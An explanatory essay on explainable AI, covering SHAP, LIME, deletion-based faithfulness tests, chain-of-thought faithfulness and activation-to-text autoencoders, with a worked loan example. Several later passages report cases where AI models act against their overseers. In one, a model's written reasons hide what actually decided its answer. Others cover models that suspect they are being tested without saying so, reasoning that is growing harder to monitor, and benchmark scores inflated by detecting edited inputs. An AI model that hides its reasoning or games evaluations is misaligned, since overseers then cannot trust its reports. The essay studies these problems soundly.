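# Faithful explanations and valid reasons in explainable AI

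## Explaining a model and justifying a decision

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is research that aims to make the outputs of AI models understandable to people. An explanation is an account of how or why a model produced an output. A justification is an account of why a decision is acceptable under a legal, professional or moral standard. People often expect an explanation to justify a decision, but it may not. A bank can report exactly how its software arrived at a refusal without giving any reason that entitles it to refuse.

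Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, describe such a refusal. An applicant for a loan earns 900 euros a month, has a stable job and has defaulted twice in the recent past. The lender's software estimates the probability that an applicant will fail to repay, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the lender turns down anyone whose estimate exceeds a threshold. This applicant scores 0.8 and gets no loan. The explanation breaks the score into parts:

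0.4 (base score) + 0.2 (low income) + 0.3 (two recent defaults) − 0.1 (stable job) = 0.8

A higher score is worse for the applicant, so the job is the only item that helps.

The software is a trained model, a function whose internal numbers a computer has adjusted to fit the records of past borrowers. No programmer specified that two defaults should lower the score by 0.3. The facts that go into the model, such as income, employment and credit history, are its features, and a method that assigns each feature a share of the responsibility for an output is a feature attribution. The base score of 0.4 is the model's average output across the data, so the attribution explains why this borrower's score differs from the average. It does not fully explain the refusal, which also depends on the lender's threshold, because the threshold is not part of the sum.

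### How SHAP divides a score

These figures come from SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for splitting a joint result among the players who produced it. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) illustrates the rule with a shared taxi. If Alice orders the car, the fare is 10 dollars, and it rises by 10 when Bob joins. If Bob orders it, the fare is 15 dollars because his customer rating is lower, and it rises by 5 when Alice joins. The total is 20 dollars either way. Each person's Shapley value is the average of what they add to the fare in the two cases, which is 7.50 dollars for Alice and 12.50 for Bob.

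In SHAP the features are the players and the model's output is the fare. The calculation starts from the base score and reveals the applicant's features one at a time, noting how far the expected output moves at each step. The size of a step can depend on what came before it, since a low income may count for more in someone who has already defaulted. SHAP therefore goes through every possible order, six of them for three features, and averages. In symbols, the share of feature *i* is

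$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where *F* is the set of all features and *v(S)* is the model's expected output given only the features in *S*. Lundberg and Lee proved that no other additive division meets three conditions at once: the shares add up to the actual output, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so as to rely on it at least as much as before. For a linear model with independent features the formula shrinks to something a clerk could work out, the feature's weight multiplied by the applicant's distance from the average.

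The proof establishes how to divide the score once *v* is fixed, but not what "given only the features in *S*" should mean. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) showed in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that this choice can change which features get credit. The observational version fills in the missing features with values typical of people who share the known ones. The interventional version fills them in without regard to the known ones. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, using survey data on 25,535 Americans. The interventional version gave body mass index no credit, correctly, because the model never received it. The observational version gave it some credit because body mass index correlates with features the model did receive.

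The interventional version seems better for a refused borrower. Chen and colleagues built a default model on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, ranked each applicant's features by both versions, and then reset the top-ranked features to average values one by one. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. But with simulated drug responses that depended on 40 out of 1,000 genes, the observational ranking found more of those 40. Chen and colleagues therefore distinguish the interventional version, which describes the model, from the observational version, which describes patterns in the data.

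So the 0.3 for two defaults, computed the interventional way, describes the lender's model and does not necessarily measure how much two defaults reveal about a borrower. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives three demanding conditions under which a model's Shapley values equal the evidence in the population: the model's probabilities are the true ones, the missing features follow their real distribution among similar people, and the averaging uses probabilities rather than log odds, the logarithmic scale that many credit models use. The same paper explains refusals with an attribution that departs from these conditions, since it compares the applicant with a reference borrower who passed and averages log odds.

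### LIME, and models that people can read

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), generates many altered copies of the case, runs each through the model and records the scores. It then fits a simple formula to those scores, giving most weight to the copies that most resemble the original. Tajouri and colleagues give a worked example for a similar applicant, aged 30 with two defaults and a poor credit history. Their local score is 0.7 × defaults − 0.3 × income + 0.2 × age, which leaves out credit history.

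The formula holds only near this applicant. Babic and colleagues compare it to a straight line that touches a curve at one point, so a second applicant would get different coefficients from the same model. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged this and aimed only for accuracy in the neighbourhood of a case. The approximation becomes a problem when the recipient, like a refused applicant, does not know where that neighbourhood ends. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) likens such approximations to Newtonian physics, which serves engineers well as long as they know at what scales it breaks down.

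SHAP and LIME produce post hoc explanations, which are made after the fact for a model that people cannot read directly. The alternative is to build a model that people can read, which Mittelstadt calls intrinsic interpretability in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*. Tajouri and colleagues give the example of a loan model with three terms: −0.2 × income − 0.3 × credit history + 0.5 × recent defaults. The formula is the model itself, so there is no separate explanation that could misdescribe it.

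Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that consequential decisions should use only readable models of this kind. If a post hoc explanation matched the original model perfectly, Rudin reasons, the lender could use the explanation instead. If it matches only 90% of the time, it is wrong in 10% of cases, and nobody can tell which ones. The usual reply is that readable models predict less accurately. Gunning and Aha illustrate this trade-off in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* with a chart they describe as notional. Rudin objects that the chart isn't based on data, and that the difference in accuracy is often negligible for tabular data with meaningful features. Credit records are data of this kind, so the objection is strong for loans. It is weaker for text and images because, as Babic and colleagues point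 out, simple models are hard to build for them.

### What the figures leave out

Even if the lender settles all of this and the breakdown of the 0.8 is exact, the breakdown doesn't show whether the lender may lawfully count these facts. If the model had used the applicant's religion, SHAP would have given it a share in the same format. The rule has to come from another source, such as the European Union's Consumer Credit Directive, which Górski quotes in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (2026). The Directive limits the assessment to relevant and accurate information on income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances that is necessary and proportionate for the loan. Income plainly qualifies, and past defaults very probably do. It is less clear whether age, which carried a weight of 0.2 in the LIME formula, qualifies.

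The figures also don't show whether the facts are good grounds for refusing this person. In one of the dialogues that Tajouri and colleagues construct, the applicant replies that the defaults came from a short illness and that they have paid every debt on time since then. This is a sensible reply, and citing the figure of 0.3 would not answer it.

In *Explanation and justification*, an essay on privacy law, Hadfield uses the same kind of case to separate causes from reasons. "It wasn't profitable to lend to you" is a valid reason for a lender to refuse a loan. The applicant's race is an invalid reason, and so is the outcome of a poker game in which the loan officers used applications as chips. A brain scan might truthfully identify which region of the loan officer's brain was active during the refusal, but this would be neither a good reason nor a bad one. Hadfield says causes still matter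 because some rules are about them. A ban on racial discrimination forbids decisions that depend on race, so checking compliance means finding out what the decision depended on.

A readable model can still make unjustified decisions. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, transparent rule for allocating donor organs that weighs all the proper factors but also cuts a patient's chance by a tenth for driving a red sports car. People would lose confidence in this rule because they can see how it works.

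### Where the vocabulary came from

Explanation and justification have been confused since the start of explainable AI. Hadfield traces the field to MYCIN, a medical system developed at Stanford in the 1970s that could answer questions about its advice, so that a doctor could reject the advice if a crucial step seemed unjustified. The present name comes from a programme at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, presented the programme to prospective bidders on 11 August 2016, and work began in May 2017. In a diagram by Gunning and Aha, the explanation "justifies" the system's recommendation, but the measures beside it concern the user's satisfaction, understanding, performance and trust, and include no legal or professional standard. Lawyers joined the discussion around 2018, when the EU's General Data Protection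 Regulation took effect and they disputed whether it contained a right to an explanation. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, observed that people usually move from a description of a model to a judgement of it by intuition, without noticing. Gillis and Simons (2019), in *Explanation &lt; Justification*, argued that the whole dispute had focused on the wrong concept.

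The next phrase, "justifiable AI", has been used in different senses. Before August 2021, Hadfield used it for decisions that conform to a community's rules and norms. Wehnert (2023), in *Justifiable Artificial Intelligence*, used it for gathering evidence for and against what a language model has written. Górski applied it to credit scoring in 2026. In the same year, *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* proposed requiring legally valid justifications from AI systems, and Babic and colleagues tied justifiability to an ethically acceptable distribution of expected benefits and harms. A survey quoted in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) states the contrast between explanation and justification most plainly: a justification explains why a decision is good, and may or may not do so by explaining how it was made.

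### Four questions about one refusal

A single line between explanation and justification is too coarse for the loan, because the account can fail in at least four places:

- Does the explanation match the model? This is faithfulness, and it comes in degrees.
- Does the model follow the right rule? A learned rule that matches the conditions which ought to decide the case is a sound rationale.
- Would an expert recognise the reasons? An explanation that convinces a person, here usually someone who knows the field, has plausibility.
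- Do the reasons justify the decision?

An explanation can reproduce a model's decisions without being faithful to how the model makes them. If incomes in the lender's city closely follow neighbourhood, a second model trained only on neighbourhoods and defaults could reproduce nearly every refusal. An explanation drawn from it would attribute refusals to applicants' addresses, although the lender's model does not use addresses. Rudin suspects that something similar happened with COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race beyond the correlation of race with age and criminal history.

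Now suppose the attribution is perfect and the lender's policy is to disregard defaults that the borrower has since repaid. If the training records do not separate repaid defaults from unpaid ones, the model will apply the same 0.3 penalty to both. The explanation will describe the model accurately even though the model breaks the policy. An applicant whose defaults are still unpaid will get the correct decision, so the outcome alone will not reveal that the model used the wrong rule. Ribeiro and colleagues found a real case of this in a program that sorted online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was 94% accurate, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which were left over from the message headers.

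A model can also get the rule right and still confuse the loan officer. Suppose the policy is to judge applicants only on how likely they are to repay, and the day of the month on which people pay their phone bills does predict repayment. The pattern is sound, but no one in lending has treated it as a reason. Selbst and Barocas note that lenders and others often value machine learning because it finds such patterns, so an expert's intuition is a poor test of them.

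By contrast, any loan officer would recognise low income and two recent defaults as reasons, but they may still fail to justify this refusal. The illness may excuse the defaults, or nobody at the bank may be able to defend the threshold.

A decision can also be justified when the explanation given for it is unfaithful. The applicant may be unable to afford the loan, so that the refusal is right on grounds anyone would accept, but the bank's letter may still be wrong about what the model computed. Scholars disagree about whether this matters. Babic and colleagues hold that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if no one can explain it. Gillis and Simons hold that justification requires explanation, but they mean an explanation of the lender's aims and design choices as well as the model's arithmetic.

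## Faithfulness to the model's computation

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausible if people find it convincing. Either can occur without the other. For example, a developer could train a second program on human-written explanations and use it to explain a loan model's decisions. Loan officers would find its explanations convincing, but nothing would ensure that they matched the loan model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model arrived at the prediction.

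Expert ratings cannot test faithfulness. Experts who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation, so their ratings measure plausibility. Comparing explanations with correct answers has a similar flaw, because an explanation of a wrong prediction should be as accurate as an explanation of a right one. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject evidence that explanations improve users' decisions. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust predictions that came with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with the model's computation.

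Readable models need testing too. Rudin recommends them for consequential decisions, but Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that someone has to verify. Wiegreffe and Pinter tested attention weights, the numbers that set how much a language model draws on each word, which had once looked like a built-in explanation. They trained models that mimicked the original model's predictions with different attention weights. Being able to print some of a large network's numbers does not make the network readable, though a loan formula with three terms would pass verification easily.

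Nobody can lay a model's reasoning process beside an explanation and compare the two, so researchers test for properties that a faithful explanation ought to have. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind these tests:

- Two models that make the same predictions reason in the same way.
- A model that makes similar decisions on similar inputs reasons similarly about them.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently.

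*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) points out that many different algorithms sort a list correctly, so a substitute that matches a model's outputs may still compute them differently. The assumption that each input contributes independently to the output fails when, for example, a low income counts against a loan applicant only if they have also defaulted.

### Deleting text and measuring the effect

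For models that read text, the common tests rely on deletion. Suppose a model reads a case file and predicts the outcome, and some method extracts the passages on which the prediction supposedly rests. Sufficiency measures how well the prediction holds up when the model receives only those passages. Comprehensiveness measures how far the model's confidence falls when it receives everything else. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of text datasets in which people had marked the supporting passages, adopted both measures. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, write them so that each lies between 0 and 1:

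$$\text{Suff}(\alpha) = 1 - \max\big(0,\; p(\hat{y}\mid x) - p(\hat{y}\mid x, \alpha)\big)$$

$$\text{Comp}(\alpha) = \max\big(0,\; p(\hat{y}\mid x) - p(\hat{y}\mid x, 1-\alpha)\big)$$

Here *p(ŷ | x)* is the model's confidence in its prediction *ŷ* on the full text *x*, *α* selects the extracted passages, and *1 − α* selects the rest.

Say the model's confidence is 0.9 on the full file, 0.8 on the passages alone and 0.7 with the passages removed. Sufficiency is 1 − (0.9 − 0.8) = 0.9, and comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. The passages look excellent on one measure and poor on the other. But if the model's confidence on a blank page is already 0.5, the whole file adds only 0.4, and neither score takes this into account. Carton and colleagues therefore rescale both by the difference between the full text and no text:

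$$\text{NormSuff} = \frac{\text{Suff}(\alpha) - \text{Suff}(0)}{1 - \text{Suff}(0)} = \frac{0.9 - 0.6}{1 - 0.6} = 0.75$$

$$\text{NormComp} = \frac{\text{Comp}(\alpha)}{\text{Comp}(1)} = \frac{0.2}{0.4} = 0.5$$

Suff(0) is the score for extracting nothing, and Comp(1) is the score for extracting the entire text. So the passages alone supply three quarters of the confidence that the file adds, and deleting them removes half of it. These fractions add up to more than 1 because the file is partly redundant, and the text left after the deletion still supports the same prediction.

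The correction can completely change how an extract is rated. One model in the study classified Wikipedia comments as personal attacks or harmless remarks, and it predicted "no attack" when it received no text. Annotators had marked no words in the comment "makes sense. have a good one." because it contained no attack. This empty extract scored 0.971 for sufficiency and 0 for comprehensiveness.

Carton and colleagues also used the measures on passages that people had marked as the basis for the right answer. In five of six datasets, RoBERTa, the most accurate language model they tried, gave these passages lower sufficiency than did logistic regression or a random forest, two older and simpler methods. Some low scores were the annotators' fault, as when they marked an album's release date but not its title. Others were the model's fault. Given the sentences "A man sits on a couch" and "The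 man is laying down on the couch", annotators marked "sits" and "laying", which contradict each other, but these words scored only 0.002 for sufficiency. A human-marked passage may therefore score low because the model had not learned to use it, even if it is a good reason.

Developers can also inflate the scores. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a procedure that detects whether the model has received a whole text or one with passages removed, and adjusts the output accordingly. On one dataset, it raised the comprehensiveness of attention-based passages from 0.13 to 0.61, while the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, stayed at 58.2. The score for randomly chosen passages rose from 0.05 to 0.65, although they explain nothing. The procedure works because a text with passages removed looks different from ordinary text. This difference also makes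 unmanipulated scores unreliable, since the model's confidence may drop because the text looks strange rather than because the passage is missing.

If both scores are close to 1 and nobody has cheated, the prediction depends on the highlighted passages, but the model's computation may still be a bad one. The program that separated Christian from atheist posts by leftover header words such as "Posting" would score well on both measures if the explanation highlighted those words. Deletion tests compare the model's predictions with and without certain passages, and they don't apply any standard for a good decision.

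### Correlated inputs

The word "faithful" is also ambiguous when the inputs are correlated. Suppose a lender's model reads only the applicant's postcode, and income closely tracks postcode. Let *z* be how much worse than average the postcode is and *w* how much lower than average the income is, both in standard units and normally distributed with correlation *ρ*. The model outputs *z*. The two features can be revealed in only two orders.

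The interventional Shapley value gives income 0, because revealing the income never moves the expected output of a model that does not read it, and gives the postcode all of *z*. The observational value lets the known features inform the guess about the missing ones, so the order matters. If income comes first, the expected output moves from 0 to *ρw*, because a low income makes a poor postcode more likely. If income comes second, the postcode is already known and income adds nothing. The average of the two steps gives

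$$\phi_{\text{income}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\rho w, \qquad \phi_{\text{postcode}} = z - \tfrac{1}{2}\rho w$$

If the correlation is 0.8 and an applicant is one unit worse than average on both income and postcode, income gets 0.4 and the postcode gets 0.6. Both divisions add up to the output of 1.

Chen and colleagues report that critics of the observational version want any attribution to satisfy a further condition, Dummy, which gives zero attribution to a feature that can never change the output. Critics of the interventional version reply that it runs the model on people who could not exist, such as someone with a banker's income in a district where nobody earns that much. This is harmless in the postcode model, which is linear, but a complicated model's outputs for impossible people may be arbitrary. Six years later, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still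 called the choice "a source of controversy".

For a refused applicant, either version can be misleading. Income is an acceptable reason for refusing credit and a postcode is a doubtful one, so the observational version would make this lender's decision look better founded than it was. But if the lender had deleted ethnicity from the records and kept the postcode, the interventional version would give ethnicity a share of zero. That figure would describe the software accurately but would not address a regulator's suspicion that the postcode stands in for ethnicity. Chen and colleagues suggest the observational version as one tool for finding such hidden dependence, though they add that a plain correlation analysis can also find it. An explanation that gives income a share of 0.4 or 0 is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which version produced the figure.

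### Explanations that language models write

Large language models can write explanations of their own answers. An explanation may follow the answer or come before it as a chain of thought, a series of written steps that leads up to the answer and often improves it. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) argued that the models' training favours plausibility, because it rewards text that people find coherent, and that nothing comparable rewards faithfulness.

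A model's written reasons can differ from the cause of its answer. Turpin and colleagues asked a model whether the sentence "David Silva took a throw in" was plausible, with "implausible" as option A and "plausible" as option B. The model chose B and explained that throw-ins are common in football. When the researchers swapped the labels, the model again chose B, which now meant "implausible", and explained that goalkeepers or defenders usually take throws and midfielders like Silva do not. The option's position seems to have decided the answer, but neither explanation mentioned it.

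A written explanation isn't part of the input, so a tester can't check it by deleting it, as they could with a passage extracted from the input. Sun (2026) reviews other tests in the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. In the counterfactual test, researchers insert a word into the input. If this changes the answer, a faithful explanation should mention the word. For example, if adding "divorced" to a loan application turns an approval into a refusal, the tester looks for "divorced" in the stated reasons. Critics object that this checks only whether the model's answer and explanation agree. The model could produce the two by different internal processes and still pass.

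Testers can also alter the steps in a model's chain of thought. Lanham and colleagues cut the chain short or inserted mistakes and recorded whether the answer changed. If it stayed the same, the model had probably not depended on the written steps. Other researchers plant a hint in the question and check whether the chain mentions it. A third approach is to train the model to forget the knowledge behind a step and then ask the question again. Sun reports objections to the last two methods. A chain may omit an influential hint because the model had limited room to write, and forgetting irrelevant or shuffled material can also change the answer substantially.

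Sun and colleagues trained models to score better on one of these tests, then measured their scores on the others. Gains on one tampering test did not consistently carry over to other tampering tests, and the tampering and forgetting tests were related, but not symmetrically. They conclude that the tests capture different aspects of faithfulness. A developer who calls a model's reasoning "faithful" based on one score therefore gives readers very little information.

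Written reasoning is also becoming a poorer guide to what models do. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A chain of thought can omit most of the model's computation even if every step it contains is accurate.

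### Translating internal activity into text

If models compute more than they write down, an obvious alternative is to read the computation directly. For each word it processes, a language model computes long lists of numbers called activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a pair of models at Anthropic to translate these lists into English. One model, the verbalizer, writes a short description of an activation. The other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for reducing the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations. On three Claude models, the pairs explained 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance in the activations, where a reconstructor that always guesses the average activation scores 0 and a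 perfect copy scores 1.

The method helped explain why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model switched languages, so the researchers searched the training data. They found prompts that had been translated into English but were paired with answers left in the original language. In another test, Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, converted the edit back into numbers and added them to the model's activations. The rhyme changed accordingly about half the time.

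But the descriptions also contain many invented claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a substantial share of the checkable claims about the input text were false, and that this share stayed roughly flat during training. They advise users to read for recurring themes and to distrust specific details. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the four pairs that Anthropic had released for open models, and found that the text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the claims. The descriptions were still useful, since another model given only a description could pick the true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, usefulness and invention increased together.

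A claim that the text doesn't support can still be faithful to the model, which might represent a king the text never mentions. This defence is limited, however. One description gave the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell for a text that gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell.

*How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* shows that the reconstruction score depends little on whether the explanations are true. Before the main training, the verbalizer normally learns from Claude's summaries of text snippets. The experimenters had Claude write deliberately false summaries instead, then trained a verbalizer and reconstructor for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in the usual way. This pair explained 68% of the variance, against 70% for a pair trained with honest summaries, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. One likely reason for the high score is that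 even the false summaries quoted the snippet's last word correctly, which is very useful to the reconstructor. The honest pair also produced mostly implausible statements, and its share of plausible ones fell from 21% to 7.6% during training.

Training did remove some kinds of nonsense. When the experimenters added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary, the verbalizer dropped it within 100 rounds, because a sentence that never varies doesn't help distinguish one activation from another.

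Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that no reconstruction score could establish faithfulness. They imagine a description whose first part lists the apologetic words that trigger a state and whose second part interprets the state as a decision to break bad news gently. The first part is enough to identify the state. The second is a claim about what the state does, and training would reward it only for improving the reconstruction, whether or not it was true. Similarly, a witness can describe a suspect well enough for police to identify the person in a line-up without knowing what the suspect did.

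Researchers have to change an internal state to find out what it does. In Šekrst and Geld's standard example, researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they replaced an internal feature associated with Texas with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the feature had not played the role they assigned to it, the model would probably have given a different answer. The couplet experiment is the same kind of test, so the objection applies to the score but not to everything Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did.

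This standard is harder to meet in the cases where people most want to use the tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the descriptions to detect when a model suspects that it is being tested but does not write this down. Nobody can observe such a suspicion directly. They found more signs of it in test transcripts than in ordinary use, and fewer after making the tests more realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use, but point out that the state might represent artificial wording or a benchmark's format rather than a belief about being tested.

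Asking these tools to state their confidence does not solve the problem. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) studied activation oracles, which are related models that answer questions about another model's activations. The oracles had to recover a secret word that the researchers had trained into a model and that never appeared in its outputs. None of the four oracles gave a useful confidence figure when asked to write one down. Agreement among twenty sampled answers worked better, and scoring each candidate word worked best when the auditor could list the possible words in advance.

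In December 2026 Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team was prioritising research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team's long-term aim had been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. The company already runs monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A year earlier, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) had described a similar move at Google DeepMind away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Two of the leading groups in the field have thus turned to partial accounts of their models that they can use soon. For the most capable models, the practical question is now how unfaithful an explanation can be and still be useful.

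### How faithful an explanation has to be

Jacovi and Goldberg think that a demand for perfect faithfulness is bound to fail. An explanation simplifies the model's computation, so it loses information, and a determined critic will always find an input on which the explanation and the computation differ. They propose asking instead whether a method is faithful enough for a given task or region of inputs.

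Some critics find this too lenient towards post hoc methods such as LIME, whose local formula works in a completely different way from the model it approximates. They argue that drawing conclusions about the model from the formula is rationalisation, like deciding out of habit and thinking up respectable reasons afterwards. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), Will Fleisher answers this "rationalisation objection" by proposing to treat post hoc explanations as idealised models, which scientists often learn from even though they misdescribe their subject. The ideal gas law, for example, falsely treats molecules as points that do not attract one another, but it still helps people understand why a gas resists compression. Similarly, a straight line misdescribes a curved model but can still show which features matter near a particular applicant.

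This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a false explanation cannot explain, because that principle would rule out much of physics along with LIME. Philosophers usually hold that an explanation must be true, a requirement they call factivity. Andrés Páez questioned this requirement in 2019 in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that many machine-learning models make it impossible to satisfy, and that the proper goal is understanding, which does not require strict truth. Whether an approximation gives understanding then depends partly on who is using it and for what. Šekrst and Geld reply that their objection still applies when the goal is understanding, because a description that merely identifies the right activation does not help an auditor who wants to know whether a model is pursuing a hidden aim.

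In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (2022), John Zerilli argues that explanations of AI decisions can reasonably refer to beliefs and aims, as explanations of human actions do, even when no fuller account of the network's computation supports them. We can explain that someone took an umbrella because she thought it would rain and wanted to stay dry, without first giving a matching account of her neurons. Similarly, a lender might explain that the system treats recent defaults as a sign of trouble and aims to keep losses down.

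The comparison with people helps Zerilli less than it first seems to, because everyday explanations are often wrong about causes. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which Johansson and colleagues showed participants photos of two faces, asked them to choose the more attractive one, and then secretly handed them the other photo. Many participants did not notice and gave reasons for a choice they had never made. The researchers caught the error only because they had a separate record of the choice. A belief-and-aim explanation of an AI system likewise needs an independent check, such as whether it predicts what the system does in new cases. For example, if the system "treats defaults as a sign of trouble", then removing a default from the application should lower the risk score.

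Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran roughly this kind of check. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the instructions indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and it nearly always gave an even one. The researchers then edited the description of a single activation so that even numbers incurred a penalty, fed the change back in, and got odd numbers much more often. Šekrst and Geld object that the edited state might be a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards certain outputs rather than a belief. The objection may not matter much to someone who explains at Zerilli's level, since the explanation in terms of reward predicted the intervention's effect. But it matters a great deal to an auditor who needs to know whether the same state will govern behaviour in a different setting.

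Boris Babic and Glenn Cohen raise a more practical difficulty in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, a 2023 law review article: a local formula fitted to one applicant fails for the next. Suppose a model adds 0.2 to the risk score for each default if the applicant earns less than 1,500 euros a month, and adds nothing if the applicant earns more. For an applicant with two defaults who earns 900 euros, LIME would produce a formula in which each default adds 0.2, but if the applicant earned 3,000 euros, the defaults would add nothing. Both formulas are accurate where they apply, yet they would seem to come from two different lenders. Neither would show the cut-off at 1,500 euros, which is the part of the rule that applicants would most want to dispute.

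Fleisher could answer that the ideal gas law also breaks down outside its range, but physicists apply that law to many gases, so what they learn from one helps with the next. LIME produces a new formula for every applicant. Babic and Cohen's objection therefore defeats many applications of Fleisher's general point, but not the point itself. A local formula can help a developer who wants to know why one case went wrong and can run the model again on others, but it does not give a refused applicant the lender's rule.

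Critics and defenders both need a way to tell useful simplifications from misleading ones. Emily Sullivan's 2024 paper *SIDEs* ("separating idealization from deceptive explanations") proposes one. Sullivan agrees with Fleisher that falsehood is not in itself a problem, and asks whether a method's particular distortions can be part of a successful idealisation. This standard is not currently met by the leading feature-importance methods and counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have had to be different for another outcome. Sullivan suggests remedies.

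Whether a distortion is successful depends on how the explanation is used. Treating a nonlinear model as linear is harmless for a developer looking for a bug in one region of the data, but it misleads a loan applicant who takes the coefficients for the lender's policy and spends a year changing the wrong thing. The same is true of descriptions of a model's activations. A researcher who treats "the model suspects a test" as a hypothesis and checks it by intervening on the model loses little if the description is wrong. A regulator who accepts the same description without testing it could clear a dangerous system. Šekrst and Geld therefore want the standard of proof to rise with the harm a mistake could cause. In their view, a published error rate may be enough for exploratory work, but in an audit every claim about what a state does should pass an intervention test before it is recorded.

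## Correct decisions reached by a legally wrong rule

An explanation can describe a model's computation perfectly while the model applies the wrong rule. This is hard to check with real decisions, because nobody has a complete statement of the correct rule to compare the model with. Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, avoided the difficulty by inventing a welfare benefit and generating cases from its conditions. The benefit covers a pensioner's expenses for visiting a spouse in hospital, and an applicant must meet all six conditions:

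- They have reached pensionable age, which is 60 for a woman and 65 for a man.
- They have paid contributions in at least four of the last five relevant years.
- They are married to the patient.
- They are not absent from the UK.
- Their capital does not exceed £3,000.
- They live less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

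A program generated 2,400 cases, half of them eligible. Each case contained the 12 facts that the conditions mention and 52 irrelevant numbers. Bench-Capon used the cases to train three neural networks with one, two and three hidden layers (layers of connected units between the input and output). The networks classified 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75% of 2,000 new cases correctly, respectively.

Bench-Capon then built test cases that met every condition except one, and varied the facts relevant to that condition. In the distance test, all three networks accepted every case. In the age test, the networks with one and two hidden layers accepted applicants of almost any age, including small children. The network with three hidden layers responded to age, but its threshold was far too low, and it set the thresholds for men and women 15 years apart instead of five. It was also the least accurate of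 the three, so anyone choosing by accuracy would have rejected the only network that had learned anything about age.

### How four conditions give 99% accuracy

The high scores come from how the program generated the ineligible cases. For each condition, it generated 200 cases that failed it and filled in the other facts at random, so most of these applicants failed several conditions, with an average of 4.1 out of six. Someone who lives at the wrong distance has usually also paid too few contributions or saved too much, so a network can correctly refuse them on those grounds.

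Bench-Capon worked out how many errors this would leave. Suppose that a network knows *k* of the six conditions and treats the rest as satisfied, and that a random applicant passes any given condition half the time. The network will wrongly accept only people who were meant to fail one of the unknown conditions and who happen to pass all the known ones. Bench-Capon's counts follow the formula

$$\text{errors} = \frac{200\,(6-k)}{2^k}$$

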